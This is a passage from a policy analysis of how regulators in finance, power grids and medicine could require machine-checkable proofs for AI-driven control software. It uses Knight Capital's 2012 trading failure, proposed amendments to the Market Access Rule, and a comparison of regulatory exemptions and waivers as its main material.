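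These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a fund cannot run the checks itself and assure the broker that they work. The broker may, however, delegate some of them to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must then certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

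The rule covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers', and it applies whether an order comes from a person, a simple program or a neural network. The SEC therefore doesn't have to define AI, a task that would be difficult for NERC and the FDA. A fund can also replace its model every week without the broker having to change its checks.

The controls need only be "reasonably designed" to stop bad orders. This is a weakness because a broker can argue that its design was reasonable if it passed ordinary tests, even if nobody examined every route from the trading software to the exchange. Some firms don't meet even this standard. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of findings by the body that supervises American brokers, describes firms that let exchanges set their financial limits for them and others that kept no list of the systems and limits they had examined in their annual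 reviews.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its order router was software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 a fault in the router cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

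In July 2012 Knight installed new code to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. While handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

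Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

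The SEC found that Knight's controls were not reasonably designed. Knight had no adequate check on orders as they left the router and no automatic capital limit for the whole firm. When it reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC 2013) and to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls.

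### What a proof would have caught

An engineer could have tried to prove that the router never buys or sells more shares than the customer ordered. The attempt would have failed for Power Peg after 2005, because the code no longer tracked how many shares it had traded. That failure would have exposed the fault seven years before the crash, if the attempt had covered code Knight no longer meant to use. A proof about the new code alone would have succeeded, but the eighth server would still have run the old code.

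A proof about the firm's limits would have been more useful. If Knight had tried to prove that no order that would breach its capital limit could leave the firm, its engineers would have found that they couldn't, because the monitoring system could not block orders. They would have had to build a limiter after the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a limiter enforcing the account's $2 million limit might have stopped the trading in about a second. It would not have mattered which server was faulty, as long as every order went through the limiter.

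No proof would have made staff read the e-mails or prevented the mistaken attempt at repair. A proof about the correct software also would not have shown that the technician had copied it to every server. Knight could have prevented this mistake with a second technician and a checklist, which cost much less than a proof. A server could also check a cryptographic fingerprint of its software at startup and connect to the market only if the fingerprint matched the verified version.

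In an earlier accident at Knight, in October 2011, a trading desk used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Each order might have been within every limit. A limiter can keep such a loss small, but it can't recognise false prices unless it has another source of prices to compare them with.

### Exchanges, European firms and banks

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI in 2014 for exchanges, clearing agencies and some other important trading venues. These organisations must have policies reasonably designed to keep their systems secure, reliable and able to handle enough orders. They must test the systems, review them every year, plan for disasters and report significant failures to the SEC. The regulation does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

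Most of the technical evidence that Regulation SCI requires comes from tests and reviews. An exchange's matching logic is easier to prove correct than a trading model, so the SEC could reasonably ask exchanges for proofs first. These proofs would show that the exchange handled orders correctly, but not that the orders were sensible.

The European Union has more detailed requirements for trading firms. Under a regulation known as RTS 6, which has applied since 2018, a firm must test a trading algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, in an environment separate from the live market. It must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits such as caps on the number of securities and the size of orders. It must have pre-trade controls and a "kill function" that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that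 triggers them. Every year the firm must assess its own compliance and produce a report for its senior management to approve.

Several of these rules address Knight's mistakes. A kill function could have ended the incident in the first few minutes, if someone had known when to use it. But RTS 6 still relies on tests. For example, a firm has to check that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. This is a useful test of capacity, but it shows little about how a neural network will trade in new conditions.

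How well trading controls work depends heavily on where a firm sets its limits, as a mistake at Citigroup's London business showed in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm about £62 million in 2024. No AI was involved. A proof that the firm's controls followed their written rules might still have succeeded, because the rules themselves allowed far too much.

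In January 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority and national authorities began a joint review of how firms use pre-trade controls. Britain, which kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, reviewed trading firms' controls in 2025. A proof requirement would need better limits, and such reviews could help regulators set them.

American banks follow separate guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money by relying on a faulty model. From 2011 the main document was SR 11-7, which called for banks to validate their models and have independent, knowledgeable people challenge them. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The three regulators also withdrew guidance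 on credit scoring and on models that detect money laundering, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The agencies' reason, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A small neural network that predicts bond prices would therefore fall under the guidance, but a large language model agent that decides which bonds to buy would not.

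This leaves out the systems that are hardest to validate. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned in July. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. It would therefore be a poor place to put a proof requirement. Under the Market Access Rule, by contrast, an AI agent's order that a bank's broker sends to a stock exchange must pass the same checks as any other order.

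### The CFTC's fight over source code

In November 2015, the CFTC proposed much stricter rules for futures trading, called Regulation AT. They would have made some automated traders register with the agency and required pre-trade controls at trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and exchanges. They would also have required standards for developing and testing algorithms.

Most of the controversy was about source code. Firms would have had to keep their code and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret, and they feared that officials might leak it or hackers might steal it from the government. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, also opposed the requirement. In 2016 the CFTC proposed requiring a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners before an inspection, but this compromise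 did not settle the dispute.

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and adopted three broad principles instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must subject all electronic orders to pre-trade controls, and must promptly report significant disruptions to the agency. Each exchange has considerable freedom in how it does this.

Firms had good reason to worry about their secrets, and access to source code might not have helped the CFTC much. An official who read a large trading program could easily miss a fault like Knight's. A neural network's code would probably reveal even less about when the network would buy or sell. A proof about a limiter would give the agency stronger evidence and expose far less, because the limiter contains no trading strategy.

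### What the CFTC has said in 2026

In March, the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, created an Innovation Task Force to develop a regulatory framework for AI and autonomous systems, among other technologies (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Chairman Selig Announces Formation Of New Innovation Task Force*, 2026). In May, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026) reported him saying that the agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it supervises. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* adds that the CFTC was already meeting companies that wanted to put AI models into trading advice software and exchange functions. Selig thought that trading and advice algorithms would need guardrails but did not want to stifle innovation.

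Selig could act unusually quickly because in April he was the only member of the CFTC, which normally has five. Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Chairman Set to Adopt Rules Solo as Panel Vacancies Persist* (2026) reports that he was prepared to adopt rules alone. Such a rule would have faced no dissent inside the commission, and a later commission with more members might be quicker to reverse it.

His other plans suggest he would prefer a light rule. They include restoring an exemption that lets managers of some private funds avoid registration, according to Willkie's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Some in the industry want AI in the markets sooner. John Lothian News quotes Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, telling a CFTC advisory committee that the government should let AI companies release their newest models as soon as they can.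 Wilson argued that this would reduce risk to the markets, including from hacking. New models may help defend against hackers, but that doesn't mean they will trade safely.

In September the CFTC announced a series of public forums, starting on 28 October with one on AI and "agentic finance", in which AI agents carry out transactions for people or firms. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) reports that panellists would discuss which existing requirements apply when an agent trades for someone. The agenda included no regulatory decision. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that, at the forum, Selig promised a "grounded" approach that took account of the risks, and that he asked the industry for advice.

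The CFTC then proposed a rule on 3 December to protect retail traders. AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026) lists measures on marketing, incentives, access to clearing and the protection of clearing members' property. These measures would not limit trading software.

### A proof requirement for the Market Access Rule

The SEC could build on its existing rule without waiting for the CFTC. It proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, adopted it that November and made most of it binding in July 2011. It had to consider 47 comment letters but did not need the industry's approval in a ballot, as NERC would. An amendment might read:

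> (1) A broker or dealer that sends orders to a market without a person approving each one shall hold a machine-checkable proof that every such order passes through a limiter. (2) The proof shall show that the limiter blocks any order that would increase exposure to a level above a credit or capital threshold, assuming that any combination of outstanding orders may be executed. (3) When the order is part of a customer's order, the proof shall also show that the total bought or sold cannot exceed what the customer requested. (4) The proof shall cover the software and settings of every machine that can send orders. A machine whose software or settings differ from those in the proof shall be unable to connect to the market. (5) The chief executive shall certify each year that an independent checker has accepted the proof for all such machines.

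The second clause has to cover outstanding orders because the market may execute them at any moment. The SEC found that some of Knight's position limits ignored such orders. Let q be the number of shares the firm holds in one stock, with a negative number for a short position. Let b be the number in its outstanding buy orders and s the number in its outstanding sell orders. If p is a cautiously high price, the largest exposure the firm could end up with is

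W = p × max(|q + b|, |q − s|).

The first term is the position if the market executes every buy order and no sell orders, and the second is the opposite case. Every other outcome lies between them. For a firm with many stocks, the limiter adds up the results.

Suppose the firm holds 40,000 shares, has outstanding orders to buy 30,000 and sell 10,000, and uses a price of $25. Its largest possible position is 70,000 shares, so W is $1.75 million. If the threshold is $2 million, the limiter must block an order to buy 15,000 more, because W would rise to $2.125 million. A limiter that ignored outstanding orders would count only 55,000 shares, worth $1.375 million, and let the order through.

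The proof that W never passes the threshold while p stays the same has three cases. When the market executes an order, W cannot rise because it already included the resulting position among the possible outcomes. Cancelling an order cannot raise W either, because it leaves fewer possible outcomes. A new order can raise W, but the limiter blocks any order that would put W above the threshold. If the market price rises above p, the firm must raise p, and W may then exceed the threshold without any new order. The limiter would still allow orders that do not increase W, so the firm could sell its holdings.

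A real broker has many servers, which makes the proof harder. Suppose exposure is $1.9 million and two servers each receive an order worth $80,000 at the same instant. Each server calculates that exposure would be $1.98 million and approves its order, but together the orders bring it to $2.06 million, which is over the limit. Tests could easily miss this mistake because it happens only when the orders arrive at almost the same time. A proof would expose it because a proof has to cover every possible timing.

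The broker could give each of eight servers its own allowance of $250,000. The total could then never exceed $2 million, and the servers would not need to communicate. But one server might use up its allowance and reject good orders while another had plenty left. Sharing a single allowance among the servers would require a more complicated limiter and a longer proof.

A proof doesn't slow trading, because engineers complete it beforehand and the limiter does only simple arithmetic for each order. Cost is a more serious objection. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC estimates that 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year complying with the existing rule. With equipment and software, this comes to about $92,000 per broker, or $46 million for the industry. Knight lost ten times that total in 45 minutes. A small broker could buy a verified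 limiter from a supplier and set only its own thresholds, but a mistaken assumption in a popular product could then affect many brokers at once.

An SEC examiner could make much the same checks as a grid auditor, but on every server that can send orders. The broker could keep its trading models secret throughout, which would avoid most of the dispute over Regulation AT. The SEC could also penalise a broker for a missing proof before an accident happened, without having to show that the broker's controls were unreasonable.

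Setting the thresholds would need human judgement. If Knight had set its capital limit at $10 billion, even a limiter that worked perfectly would have let all its unwanted trades through. The SEC could require brokers to justify their thresholds relative to their capital.

### What the amendment cannot specify

Limits on exposure do not prevent market manipulation. One illegal form is spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they are executed. For instance, a trader might offer to buy 50,000 shares to make demand look strong, sell 1,000 at the higher price that results, and then cancel the large order. An honest trader might place the same orders and cancel the large one after seeing some news, so the orders alone do not show whether the trader intended to cancel from the start. The problem is worse with an AI that has learned from its profits, since it might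 find this strategy without anyone having intended it.

The SEC could require proof that a limiter enforces narrower rules, such as blocking any order that would trade with another order from the same firm, or keeping every order in the market for half a second. But a manipulator could wait slightly longer before cancelling, while honest dealers who could not quickly cancel outdated prices would protect themselves by offering worse ones. A fund can also trade through several brokers, each of which sees only part of its trading. If five brokers each allow the fund $5 million of exposure, it can build up $25 million without breaking any of their limits.

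Many firms may also sell at once. Suppose 50 firms use AI models that react similarly to bad news, and each firm's limiter lets it sell up to $20 million of shares a minute. Together they can sell $1 billion a minute. If buyers will take only $400 million a minute near the current price, the price will fall sharply even though every limiter works as proved, and the fall may prompt the models to sell more.

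In principle, the SEC could divide the $400 million among the firms, as a broker divides its limit among servers. Each firm could then sell up to $8 million a minute. But this would restrict a firm even when the other 49 were not selling. Also, nobody knows in advance how much buyers will take, and that amount usually shrinks in a crisis, when the limit would matter most.

Exchanges are better placed to respond because they see orders from many firms. American stock markets already stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% in a day before mid-afternoon. An exchange could prove that its software always carries out this halt. The halt gives people time to look for errors and decide whether to buy, but they may still not buy, and the same models may resume selling when trading restarts.

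## How exemptions from safety rules are granted

Most safety rules allow some exemptions. How far an exemption weakens a rule depends on who grants it, what the applicant must show, what replaces the waived requirement, who learns of the exemption, and when it ends. An exemption does little to weaken a rule if an inspector grants it to one power station for a year in return for extra guards, but the rule may have no effect if any company can exempt itself privately and permanently.

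### Exceptions for old grid equipment

The grid's first mandatory cybersecurity standards, as NERC wrote them, let companies excuse themselves by applying "reasonable business judgment" or, for some requirements, by recording an "acceptance of risk" instead of complying. In Order No. 706, FERC (2008) approved the standards but told NERC to remove both phrases. Courts overrule the business judgment of company directors only in extreme cases, so the first phrase would have made the standards hard to enforce. The utility Entergy defended acceptance of risk as a long-established practice of senior managers. FERC replied that the risk must be acceptable for the whole grid, which one company's managers cannot decide.

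FERC preferred "technical feasibility exceptions". In a later order on the procedure, it said it had meant the term to be interpreted narrowly and case by case, allowing for safety and operational concerns but not for business judgment. NERC's *Appendix 4D to the Rules of Procedure* (2016) allows an exception if compliance would be technically impossible, bad for reliability, unachievable by the deadline, unsafe, in conflict with another law, or far more expensive than its benefits justify. The company applies to the regional body that enforces NERC's standards, and that body normally decides within 60 days. The company must also take other measures that give at least comparable security, such as isolating the device from the rest of the network. The exception does not need an end date.

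In June 2024 there were 329 exceptions in force, covering 11,051 pieces of equipment, according to NERC's *Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024). They belonged to 94 companies, about a third of the 270 with systems important enough to qualify. Of these exceptions, 294 were granted because compliance was not technically possible, and only three because of cost. The most common kind, with 140 exceptions, was for a rule requiring devices to limit failed login attempts or raise an alert about them. Very few exceptions had an end date, but 44 ended during the year, mostly because companies had replaced old equipment with equipment that could comply.

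Regional bodies approved 78 requests that year, including changes to existing exceptions, and refused seven. One was refused by accident, one had been sent to the wrong region, and the rest had wrong equipment counts or sought exceptions that proved unnecessary. No request was refused because its substitute measures were too weak. That may be because companies apply only when they have a good case, or because reviewers rarely challenge them. NERC reports no harm to reliability, but that is the judgement of a task force from NERC and the regional bodies that approve the exceptions.

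### The self-applied exception of 2026

NERC wanted to drop this procedure because of the paperwork. In 2024 it proposed standards that replaced "where technically feasible" with "per system capability" in nine requirements, and added the new phrase to six requirements that had never allowed exceptions. A company whose system could not perform a required action would no longer have to apply for an exception. It would record the limitation, choose an equally effective alternative itself, and show the records to an auditor if asked. NERC's example of such a system was a "black box" device whose built-in software has few settings.

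In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved the standards in March but did not accept that it and NERC would learn of companies' exceptions only when an audit happened to find them. The duty to provide an alternative also appeared only in NERC's petition and comments, not in the standards or any other NERC document. FERC therefore ordered NERC to write clear criteria for using the exception, to make companies report their use of it, and to send FERC an annual report with anonymised totals. A company must name the requirement, explain why it needs the exception and describe the alternative in its report, but it does not need approval beforehand.

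NERC did not expect the new wording to produce many more exceptions, but the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade group, expected companies to need more of them as standards required more advanced features. FERC left NERC free to put the criteria in guidance instead of a binding rule. The order lets companies adopt the standards early, starting in late November 2026. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies, announced a NERC session on 7 December about early adoption and how to report exceptions. Compliance becomes mandatory in July 2028, and FERC's first annual report is due a year later.

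### How the same wording could excuse an AI model

Suppose NERC adopted the draft requirement that each company hold a machine-checkable proof that its redispatch software's commands keep flows within limits, but added its new phrase "per system capability" to win the ballot. A utility could then buy a very large neural network, run the best available verification tool for a week without getting an answer, and record that the system is incapable of meeting the requirement. Under NERC's interpretation of the phrase, the utility would no longer need a proof. A neighbouring utility with a network small enough for the tool to handle would still need one, so utilities would have a reason to buy the model that is hardest to verify.

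FERC's conditions would expose this, but whether they stopped it would depend on which alternatives the criteria accepted. If a long test record counted as being as effective as proof, utilities could routinely use the exception to avoid the proof requirement. NERC could prevent that by judging the capability of the whole installation. The draft requirement lets a company prove something about a limiter instead of the AI, so a utility that could have installed a limiter should not be able to claim that its system was incapable of proof.

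The exception was originally made because nobody can add new functions to old equipment such as a twenty-year-old satellite clock. That reason also doesn't apply to AI, because a utility chooses which AI to buy.

A shortage of specialists would be a better excuse, and NERC recently allowed for one. A standard that took effect on 1 October 2026 requires solar, wind and battery plants to keep running through brief disturbances in voltage and frequency. There were too few qualified manufacturers and vendors for every owner to meet the design requirements on time. ReliabilityFirst told companies about a new guide to enforcement discretion, which means announcing that a requirement will not be enforced even though it still applies in law. A similar shortage could easily occur in the first years of a proof requirement, because few engineers have experience verifying control software.

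### Medical software that the FDA leaves alone

Congress has put some software for health professionals outside the FDA's authority over devices. Covington lists four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or patterns of signals, such as a continuous heart trace. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, rather than rely mainly on the software.

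This last condition keeps a program under regulation if a doctor cannot check its reasoning, whereas NERC's phrase may exempt a system on the grid from a requirement because it is opaque.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that reduces how much software it regulates. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave one answer instead of a list of options was a medical device. The FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that such software is still legally a device and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The agency can therefore reverse that choice without going to Congress. It issued the guidance without asking for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

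The limits of the exemption are unclear. A program can predict a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review, but it needs review if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that developers cannot tell which longer periods would qualify for the exemption, and Covington adds that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". Developers decide for themselves whether their products are exempt and need not apply, so the FDA may never learn how many of these products are in use.

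The new guidance also calls for less disclosure. A summary of the software's general approach may now be enough, which helps companies protect their technology. But a doctor who reads that a model was trained on a million patient records still cannot check why it recommended a drug for a particular patient. If the FDA accepts such summaries, the independent review condition will do little to keep opaque AI under regulation.

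An automatic insulin controller could not use this exemption, because it reads a continuous signal and no professional approves each dose. A program that recommended a single dose from a few readings typed in by a nurse might qualify, if the decision were not urgent. A company facing the special control for drug infusions could therefore avoid both the proof and FDA review by redesigning its product so that a nurse confirmed every dose. If busy nurses confirmed nearly everything, the patient would lose both protections and the confirmation would add little in their place.

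### Emergencies and pilots

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a device that has not gone through the normal process. The health secretary must first declare that the circumstances justify it. The FDA then needs to find only that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. In March 2021 it authorised an armband made by Tiger Tech, which used machine learning to look for blood flow signs that can accompany COVID-19. An authorisation lasts until the FDA revokes it or the secretary ends the declaration, which can take years. The COVID-19 authorisations did not automatically end when the public health emergency ended in May 2023.

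In December 2025 the FDA also announced a pilot for digital health products called TEMPO, which is linked to a new Medicare payment model for chronic conditions. Selected manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect and report data on how patients fare. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. This is safer than the January guidance because the agency picks the companies, knows what they are selling and receives data that might lead it to resume enforcement.

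### Orders and letters in finance

The SEC can exempt a person or transaction from most securities rules if the exemption serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. The CFTC has a similar power over futures. An exemptive order changes a company's legal duties. A no-action letter is weaker and does not bind the courts. In it, the agency's staff state that they will not recommend enforcement as long as the company does what it has described.

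The SEC has granted temporary relief from a rule that covers automated trading. Shortly before the Market Access Rule's deadline in July 2011, it gave brokers until 30 November to meet some of the rule's requirements, including automatic credit and capital limits. Brokers had asked for more time to build and test the controls.

A more recent case concerns Regulation SCI, the rule on the reliability of exchanges' and clearing agencies' systems. In December 2025, SEC staff gave a no-action letter to the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares on behalf of banks and brokers. The company wanted to record some holdings on blockchains (shared digital ledgers). The letter covers parts of Regulation SCI, among other rules, and expires three years after the blockchain service starts. The service does not use AI to trade, but an exchange that wanted to try an unproven AI system could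 ask for a similar letter.

### Waivers designed for AI

Each of these exemptions comes from one regulator and applies to one industry. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would allow waivers for AI from almost any federal regulation. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) explains that a company would ask the agency responsible for a rule to waive it for up to two years, and could renew the waiver four times, for a total of ten years. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose decision would be final. That office could also propose a faster procedure for waiving a particular rule. If the agency objected, the office could appeal and would decide the appeal itself.

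Under the proposed SANDBOX Act, applicants for a waiver would have to describe their project's benefits, its foreseeable risks and their plans to reduce those risks. They would also have to disclose the waiver publicly and report any harm within 72 hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. One advocacy group, quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, reads the bill as granting a waiver automatically if the agency does not act within 90 days. Checking a proof's assumptions about patients or power lines might well take longer.

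The SANDBOX Act would not allow waivers of statutes or state laws. But the FDA's special controls and the Market Access Rule are regulations, so a company could ask the White House to waive a proof requirement in either. It is less clear whether NERC's standards could be waived, since no federal agency writes them. The bill had not become law when AGORA, a database of AI policy, last collected its text in February 2026 (*S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025).

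Companies may not need a waiver if they can persuade an agency to rewrite its rule. Kraus reports that the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, urged the Federal Reserve to exclude generative AI from its 2011 guidance on model risk. The guidance that replaced it in 2026 excluded generative AI. Companies don't have to apply for an exclusion like this or take substitute measures, and it has no end date.

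Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already grants waivers for AI through "regulatory mitigation agreements", which relax state rules for one company. According to the National Law Review, their terms can include compensation for users, time to correct violations, and fines. Past agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

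The most ambitious agreement lets an AI system renew prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. Patients with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure can renew medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can act alone in that class. If they found no mistakes, the 3/n rule would support an error rate below about 1.2%, which could still mean up to 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals.

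In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state replied a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot was still running on 6 May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the AI should be required to have access to patients' ordinary health records. Without them, the AI may not learn of a new medicine prescribed by another doctor unless the patient mentions it.

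The contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), sets a 12-month pilot, which should end in January 2027 unless the parties extend it. Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal law still applies if the system counts as a medical device. Covington notes that the FDA's January guidance does not address AI-generated prescription renewals.

In October 2025 the British government proposed a national scheme called the AI Growth Lab, where companies could try AI products under supervision while particular rules were relaxed for a limited time. The government collected evidence until January 2026, and the plan needed new legislation. It suggested starting with areas such as healthcare and transport, but proposed keeping some protections, including safety provisions, in force throughout. The lab could therefore help a company avoid an outdated licensing rule,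 but probably not a requirement to prove that its product is safe.

### The settings compared

| Exemption | Who decides | What the applicant must show | What replaces the requirement | Who learns of it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility exception | Regional body | One of six grounds | Measures giving comparable security | Regional body, NERC; FERC gets totals | Usually no date |
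| "Per system capability" | The company | The system cannot do what the rule requires | The company's alternative, under NERC's criteria | NERC or regional body; FERC gets totals | No date required |
| FDA discretion for single recommendations | The developer, unless the FDA objects | Only one option is clinically appropriate | Review by a health professional | Possibly nobody | When the FDA changes its policy |
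| Emergency authorisation | FDA, after a declaration | The product may work and benefits outweigh risks | The FDA's conditions | The public | On revocation or end of declaration |
| No-action letter | Agency staff | Facts that persuade the staff | Conditions in the letter | The public, once published | Varies |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Agency, then the White House | Benefits, risks and plans to reduce them | The company's plan | The public | Two years, renewable to ten |
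| Utah's prescription agreement | State AI office | Terms negotiated with the state | Doctors' review of early renewals | The public | 12 months |

The FDA's discretion for single recommendations is the loosest of these exemptions, although it covers advice to professionals, who may catch a mistake. NERC's new exception would be nearly as loose without FERC's conditions. The SANDBOX Act would handle disclosure and end dates better, but it would give the final decision to an office that does not run power grids, assess medical devices or supervise brokers.

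### Why have exemptions at all?

Some controls would endanger the system they are meant to protect, so a regulator cannot safely avoid all these problems by refusing every exemption. In the proceedings on Order No. 706, public power companies gave the example of a software patch that fixes a known security flaw but might crash a control system because it has not been tested enough. In the proceedings on Order No. 919, the Bonneville Power Administration similarly said that if a utility immediately replaced an old device to add a security feature, the new one might not work with the other systems that keep the grid reliable. Other equipment, such as satellite clocks and the panels that control doors, cannot meet some requirements at all. FERC agreed that without an exception, the owners of this equipment would be out of compliance however well they protected it by other means.

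The same could happen with AI. Suppose a proof requirement takes effect after an unproved system has run a utility's dispatch for three years, leaving the operators out of practice. Making them take over immediately might be more dangerous than letting the AI continue for six months within tighter limits while engineers build a verified limiter and the operators retrain.

This argument covers systems already in service, so the rule could accept inability to comply as grounds for exemption only for equipment installed before a certain date. A company that bought an unverifiable model after that date could not claim the exemption. Every exemption should also expire by default, perhaps after a year, and the company should have to reapply to someone with no financial interest in the decision. NERC's figures suggest that companies give up exceptions mainly when they replace equipment, but an AI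 developer may replace a model every few months without making the next one easier to verify.

The substitute measure should limit the damage if the AI fails, since the company cannot show that failure is unlikely enough. For example, an exempt system might be allowed to shift 50 megawatts among power plants instead of 500. The regulator would also need to limit the total across companies. If 40 utilities each had permission for 50 megawatts and all used the same supplier's model, one fault could affect 2,000 megawatts at once. Order No. 919 requires totals by region and by requirement, but FERC would also need to know which model each company uses to notice this concentration.

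Finally, a regulator could make exemptions unprofitable. If an exempt utility had to hold at least as much power in reserve as a verified one, it would save nothing by delaying installing its limiter. Otherwise, the better unverified AI performs, the more its owners will gain from staying exempt.

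## What happens when unverified AI performs better

A regulator can easily insist on verified AI when it works about as well as the alternatives, but insisting is harder when an unverified system clearly works better. The argument that regulators would then abandon the requirement has four premises: verified systems do less, people die or lose money because of the difference, the public comes to see this harm, and regulators yield to the resulting pressure.

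### A break-even calculation

Suppose a group of hospitals treats 100,000 patients a year and can choose between two AI systems that check doctors' decisions. Each year, 1,000 patients suffer a serious error with the verified system, compared with 700 with the unverified one. But every hospital would run the same unverified model, and each year there is a chance p of a shared failure that harms 20,000 patients. For example, a faulty update might make the model overlook a dangerous combination of drugs.

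The unverified system prevents 300 more errors a year and causes, on average, 20,000p additional injuries. These are equal when

p = 300 / 20,000 = 1.5%.

The hospitals should refuse the system if p is higher, but refusing does more harm than good if p is lower. This calculation treats every injury as equally bad, although hospitals would struggle to treat 20,000 injured patients at once. Counting each of those injuries twice would lower the break-even point to 0.75%. The verified system may also fail in ways its proof does not cover, so p should be the extra risk from choosing the unverified one.

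A trial with about 15,000 patients in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 1% to 0.7%, or 300 fewer per 100,000 patients. Researchers cannot measure p, the yearly probability of a shared failure, in the same way. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 200 years without a shared failure to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1.5%. Running the system in 200 hospitals for one year would not help, because the hospitals would all fail together.

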